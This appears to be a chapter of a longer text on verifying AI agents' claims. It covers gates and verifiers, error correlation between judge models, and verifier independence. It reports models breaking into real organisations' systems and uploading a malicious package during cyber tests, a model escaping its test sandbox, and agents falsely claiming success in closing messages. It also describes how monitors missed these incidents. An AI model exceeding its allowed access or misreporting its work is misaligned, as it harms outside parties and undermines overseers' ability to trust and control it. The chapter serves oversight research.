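A gate should also check whether the agent damaged anything while doing the task. Yang, Pu and colleagues (*Task-State Governance*, 2026) built such a gate into TaskVM, a system for agents that use ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In their example, a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must stay as it is.

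TaskVM keeps three lists. The desired state holds the values the user wants, the preserved state holds the facts that must not change, and the observed state holds what the programs currently show. The task is complete only if the observed state satisfies both of the others:

**complete ⇔ (observed ⊨ desired) and (observed ⊨ preserved)**

Here ⊨ means "satisfies". When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate verifier takes new screenshots and compares them with the lists. The verifier does not see the agent's reasoning. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent cannot take credit for a value that was already right.

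TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks. Two simpler agents attempted the same tasks: one that worked directly from the screen managed 18, and one that wrote a plan first managed 17. A scoring program that could read the applications' internal data checked the results. Some of the simpler agents' failures were the kind a gate is meant to prevent. The direct agent often stopped before a web page had saved its changes, and the planning agent altered neighbouring fields in forms.

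A lead of three or four tasks out of 36 could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM differed from the other agents in more than its gate. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. All three systems used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, for every job, so TaskVM's verifier may have made the same mistakes as its agent.

The check on preserved facts covers only facts that somebody listed and that appear on the screen. If the user forgot to list the hotel booking, the gate would not detect that the agent had cancelled it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, can collect broader evidence because it runs each agent in a sandbox that can record the programs it starts, the files it changes and the network connections it opens, including activity that never appears on the screen.

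Screenshots can also mislead if the agent can edit the data they show. Evidence is one of the four things a claimant must not control, so the airline's gate should read the payment company's record. The gate could require exactly one refund of $686 to the right card and no change to the customer's other bookings.

A gate that runs at the end may also find damage too late. TaskVM therefore sorts actions by how far it can undo them. It can fully undo a draft, but it can only issue a correction for a mistaken announcement, and it cannot reverse a settled payment. The airline should check payment details both before and after the money moves.

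### Checking each claim at its source

TaskVM's results measure how often the whole system succeeded, but not how often its verifier was right. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measures a verifier's accuracy directly. The verifier, Sauron, judges finished work against a list of criteria, using both the final state of the environment and the record of the run.

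In one example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies, "Done—report updated". The 30 criteria for this task include whether the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data. Sauron checks such a criterion in several steps:

1. An AI model called the investigator searches the saved report and the record of the run. It finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
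2. It submits each finding as a claim, along with the exact place where the evidence is.
3. A separate verifier goes to that place and retrieves the content itself. It compares exact values mechanically. If a claim requires interpretation, it gives the claim and the relevant passage, and nothing else, to another model.
4. If the source does not support the claim, or the verifier cannot find it, the verifier rejects the claim and tells the investigator why.
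5. The investigator proposes a verdict, here that the agent did not meet the criterion. Sauron accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it, and it stores them with the verdict as a receipt.

If Sauron runs out of time or money before it can decide, it treats the criterion as unmet. This is another use of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, since missing evidence never produces a pass.

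Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other verifiers on 100 assistant tasks with 2,586 human-judged criteria. They scored each verifier with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the verifier catches most failures and raises few false alarms. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96. The best of the other verifiers, Gandalf, scored 0.92 and cost more to run. A verifier that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

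The researchers then planted faults in other tasks, including fabricated claims and attempts to game the grading. They made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean one. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. When it finds no fault, the odds that the work is clean therefore rise by a factor of

**0.98 / 0.03 ≈ 33**

Naturally occurring faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so this factor may be lower in practice. Sauron also depends on the harness's record of the run. If the harness altered the account data, Sauron would check the claim against false data.

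Sauron checked completed tasks, but a company could run the same checks before telling a customer that the work is done. The delay would be tolerable for many jobs, since Sauron took 17 minutes to check ten tasks one at a time.

### When the test environment was not isolated

SplitBench assumes that its containers confine the agent. That assumption is also a claim, and people can be wrong when they describe a test environment as sealed, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

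Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, knew this.

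Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. According to Anthropic, carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The July report also relied too heavily on the models' own accounts. It concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that the models had said so in their reasoning. On September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. When they made it clearer that the systems were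 real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same reasoning could mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

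The September report added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first review had missed it because the search for runs with possible internet access was incomplete. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment. It now asks the outside organisations that run such tests to verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the network during it. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still apply if somebody leaves a connection open, while a statement such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

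### What an outside check of isolation would involve

Anthropic's new practices mostly ask the organisations that run the tests to check their own environments. An outside check would put the test and its evidence in the hands of someone who did not build the environment. Several recent papers describe parts of such a check, which together could work like this:

1. **State the exact claim.** "The agent is isolated" is too vague to test. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, claims only that agents cannot find its scored files in their containers. It explicitly does not claim that they are cut off from the network.
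2. **Try to connect from inside.** The checker tries to reach an outside server under the agent's own account, because an administrator's account may have different permissions. *RecreationWorld* (2026), another benchmark, tests access to protected files this way before each run.
3. **Try the same connection from a place that should have access.** Park and Choi start a run only if the host computer can reach a test target and the agent cannot. If both attempts fail, the target may simply be switched off.
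4. **Record the traffic independently.** Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes that a verifier examine a separate record of network traffic to see whether the firewall blocked the test connection. Neither the agent nor the firewall should be able to alter that record.
5. **Test the permitted services.** An agent may get out through a service that it is allowed to use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators look for such routes and ask capable models to try to escape. Anthropic recommends close human supervision for these attempts, no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the first.
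6. **Repeat the check after changes.** Lu recommends a new check whenever a change to the environment could affect the control. In *RecreationWorld*, a failed isolation check cancels the run, so the agent's score never depends on an environment that was open.

Even a simple attempt to connect out from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. The same test would have been less useful at OpenAI, whose models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. As with the Air Force's tiger teams, a failed attack does not prove that a sandbox is secure. Lu therefore recommends adding a second boundary around the sandbox, with its own controls, and stopping the run if anything threatens that outer boundary or if the evaluators can no longer see what the agent is doing.

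## Whether a second AI model is an independent verifier

An isolation test shows whether a connection got through. Many of an agent's claims take more interpretation to check, and developers often give that job to a second AI model. This model may run on its own computer, with its own instructions and no access to the agent's reasoning. It is then a separate verifier but, like TaskVM's verifier, it may still make the same mistakes as the agent.

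Two parties have independent errors if one party's mistake about a claim doesn't make the other more likely to get it wrong. An engineer can confirm that a verifier is separate from the claimant by inspecting the system's design, but has to compare their mistakes to find out whether their errors are independent.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Since the 1970s, software engineers have relied on different versions of a program failing independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

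*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

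The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and the failures are independent, then

**P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)**

where P(none fails) is (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *p₂₇*). For the failure rates in the experiment, this predicts about 127 cases in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

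Some students had made the same mistake without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked for only one of the two angles that indicate that three points lie on a line. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested.

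The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the study anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* described the study as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the screening. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against a prediction of about 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in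 all three programming languages and with several agents.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times by itself. Voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, because those two outvote the third.

### How correlation weakens a second check

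Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

**P(both accept) = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first accepts 100, which the second then has to catch.

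| Correlation | False claims that both accept | Caught by the second model, out of the first model's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 75 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 50 |

The second model rejects 95% of all false claims in every row. A developer who tested it alone would report that figure, but the model could reject a much smaller share of the false claims that fooled the first model.

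Correlated errors make the second model's approval weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose the second model accepts 95% of the true claims that the first accepted. By the odds formula, if the two models' errors are independent, the second approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.05, or 19. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the factor falls to about 3.9.

### Errors that AI models share

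AI models from different companies learn from overlapping data, and their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers and designs, so better models may catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

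Such overlap distorts judges' scores. Kim and colleagues graded models using a judge model's own answers as the answer key. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

The overlap can be larger in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation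 of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number is

***k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)**

Nine AI judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

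When all nine judges agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human readers 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. Some of the sentences were ambiguous and people disagreed about them, so the figures may differ for claims with a definite answer.

Gorbett and colleagues found that the usual remedy, choosing a verifier from another company, helps little. They studied 15 open-weight models and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that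 share rose from 8.4% within a family to 8.9% across families. A less correlated verifier can leave the share unchanged if it makes more mistakes of its own. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester asks each model, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that says yes to both must be wrong once, and if two models do so, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It misses the error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their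 answers are consistent.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge may also favour an answer because the judge wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines "self-preference" as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave those answers. On one set of questions, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

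Removing the author's name does not reliably stop a model from favouring its own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. *UDA* cites evidence that showing the name reduces self-preference in large models and increases it in small ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries instead to reduce the bias through the style of the answers and the data used in later stages of training.

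A judge from another model family is less likely to favour the author model's style, but it may have learned the same misconception. Removing self-preference therefore doesn't make errors independent. In Jin and colleagues' work, medical models often repeated a mistake even when they could not see their first answer.

### Judges that follow confident wording

Two models can also share an error because both rely on the same misleading text. Advani tested this with 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. A program compared each system's final state with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. Advani then used a list of phrases to find closing messages that claimed success, and checked 200 by hand. The hand labels matched the phrase list's results 91.5% of the time.

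| Domain | Failed runs | Ended in a false claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, and so could object immediately if an agent said "fixed" when nothing had changed. This plausibly explains the low rate, but the comparison does not establish it. There was only one such domain, with 15 false successes. Its tasks also differed from changing bookings or returning goods, so its agents may have had other reasons to admit failure or fewer occasions to use the listed phrases. The labels cover only closing messages, so some agents may have made a false claim earlier and withdrawn it. A better test would run the same tasks with and without letting the customer check the result.

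Five AI models then judged a sample of the conversations. Advani scored the judges with AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score with any of the instructions Advani tried was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the closing message. Giving it the full requirements of the task did not help.

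The judges relied on confident wording. Three of them rated conversations that ended with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended with an admission of failure, whether or not the task had succeeded. In a second benchmark, where agents wrote no closing message and the judges saw only the sequence of actions, the best judge scored 0.54. These judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

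Newer models may do better than these five judges, which all predate the current generation. But the task will remain hard for any judge that has only the agent's account and the record of its run. Sauron did far better on different tasks, using a newer model that could open the saved files.

A simple statistical classifier that looked at word patterns scored 0.83 on new tasks. The 10% of conversations it flagged as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. It is useful for deciding which conversations to examine, but it does not verify anything. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed its classification in 20–25% of cases.

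### Three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012

Engineers who build critical systems distinguish three kinds of independence in a verifier, following IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software. The National Academies' study of the Space Shuttle's software, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, explains the same three kinds, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts them to AI agents.

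| Independence | In a software project | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not build the software form their own understanding of the problem | The verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may be a different model |
| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to test, how and when | The builder's software cannot start, configure or stop the verifier |
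| Financial | An organisation other than the developer controls the budget | The verifier's objective does not depend on the builder's success |

A verifier may have some of these kinds of independence and lack others. IEEE (2005) describes an "internal" form in which a company checks its own software with different staff. All three kinds are then weaker, because the staff may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, feel pressure from colleagues, and lose their budget when the project runs late. The standard generally calls for all three in full where a failure could kill people. NASA's *SWE-141* requires them for human spaceflight and other high-risk projects. IEEE's current edition of the standard (2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

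The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further a verifying team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them.

Financial independence addresses the problem Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, where plants paid their own auditors. An AI verifier isn't paid, but if its developer trains it to keep projects moving, it has much the same incentive to approve the work as those auditors had.

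None of the three guarantees independent errors. Knight and Leveson's students worked apart and still made the same mistakes.

### A fresh verifier of the same model

Sion and April tested how much technical independence adds when an agent writes both a program and its tests. They fixed their methods and two main hypotheses before the experiment. It used three small web services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Two outside AI models wrote the booking and loan services. Each service had a specification and a correct reference program. The researchers also had 46 faulty variants, each with one small fault that the basic tests missed but a hidden set of tests caught.

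Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A new session of the same model then served as the verifier, without seeing the builder's tests or reasoning. It wrote tests from the specification, then read the program and added more. On average, the builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults and the verifier's detected 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. The gain did not extend to the loans service, where both found the same 14 of 15 faults.

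The payment faults show that a verifier that starts fresh can catch what the builder's tests miss. To avoid charging a customer twice, the service has to recognise a repeated request even if the customer has logged in again. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a faulty version that did not recognise the repeated request after a new login. The verifier caught this fault and a similar one in six of ten opportunities.

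A verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, detected 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder. It did worse than the fresh Claude session on 13 faults and better on none. GPT-5.5 might be worse at writing these tests, and it used only about 70,000 tokens per run compared with Claude's 126,000, so the result does not show that changing providers is useless. Researchers could separate the effect of changing providers from a difference in skill by having each model build services and verify both its own and the other's.

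Every program the builder wrote was correct, so the experiment measured only whether a second test author thinks of cases the first forgot. It could not test whether a different model would avoid the builder's misreadings of the specification, and a different provider might matter more there.

### The cost of false alarms

Sion and April simulated a gate that released a program only if it passed all of the verifier's tests. With the fresh Claude verifier, the gate blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs.

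A defect in the researchers' harness, the software that ran the tests, accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had first counted as wrong. Verifiers often wrote one test to run on several inputs, but the harness called it without any input, so it failed on every program. The researchers had excluded those tests when counting detected faults, so the defect did not inflate the 95.4%. After they ran the tests properly, the figure rose to 96.1%.

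Even then, the gate blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs. By the odds formula, a block could therefore raise the odds that a program was faulty by a factor of at most

**1 / (8/15) ≈ 1.9**

This would be the limit even if the gate blocked every faulty program. The experiment can't show how many it would block, because the builder never produced a faulty program.

A gate like this turns a small error rate per test into a large one per program. Only 0.7% of the verifier's tests required something the specification did not. But if a program faces 100 tests, and each independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of correct programs will fail at least one. When the researchers removed tests that failed on the reference program, the gate blocked only 2 in 15 correct programs, but a real project has no reference program to check its tests against.

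People also learn to ignore a verifier that often raises false alarms, as happened with Cloudflare's certificate alerts. Sion and April suggest that a gate should show a person which tests the builder disputes and why. In one run, the builder correctly explained that the failing tests were missing their inputs, and anyone could have confirmed this by reading the error message. The National Academies' study recommends extra checks on any testing tools that developers and verifiers share, which in this case would have included the harness.

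### When a second model adds evidence

A second model's objection is often more useful than its approval. If it finds an input that makes a program charge a customer twice, anyone can run the program on that input and see the second charge, even if the model shares all the builder's biases. The value of its approval depends on whether it looked in the right place, and a model with the builder's biases may miss the same problems.

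For this reason, a fresh session of the same model can be worth using when its work leads to a test that somebody can run. It should work from the specification before it sees the builder's work. A second opinion on a finished report adds much less, especially if the second model reads only what the first one wrote.

A second AI model can't make up for missing evidence about the outside world, whichever model is chosen. The airline still needs the payment company's record, and a short program can check the amount and card number against it. The second model can then judge matters that need interpretation, such as whether the customer had agreed to a voucher instead. If it relies on the harness's log, its judgment depends on that log being accurate, and readers in Dai and colleagues' study missed many altered logs.

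Where a model's judgment is necessary, the airline can measure how far to trust the second model. It should collect false claims by its agent that later evidence exposed, mix them with true claims, and count how many of each the second model accepts. Testing on false claims from other sources could give the 95% in the calculation above when the figure for the agent's own false claims is 75%. The airline should choose between verifiers by these results rather than by who made them, and repeat the test when either model changes.
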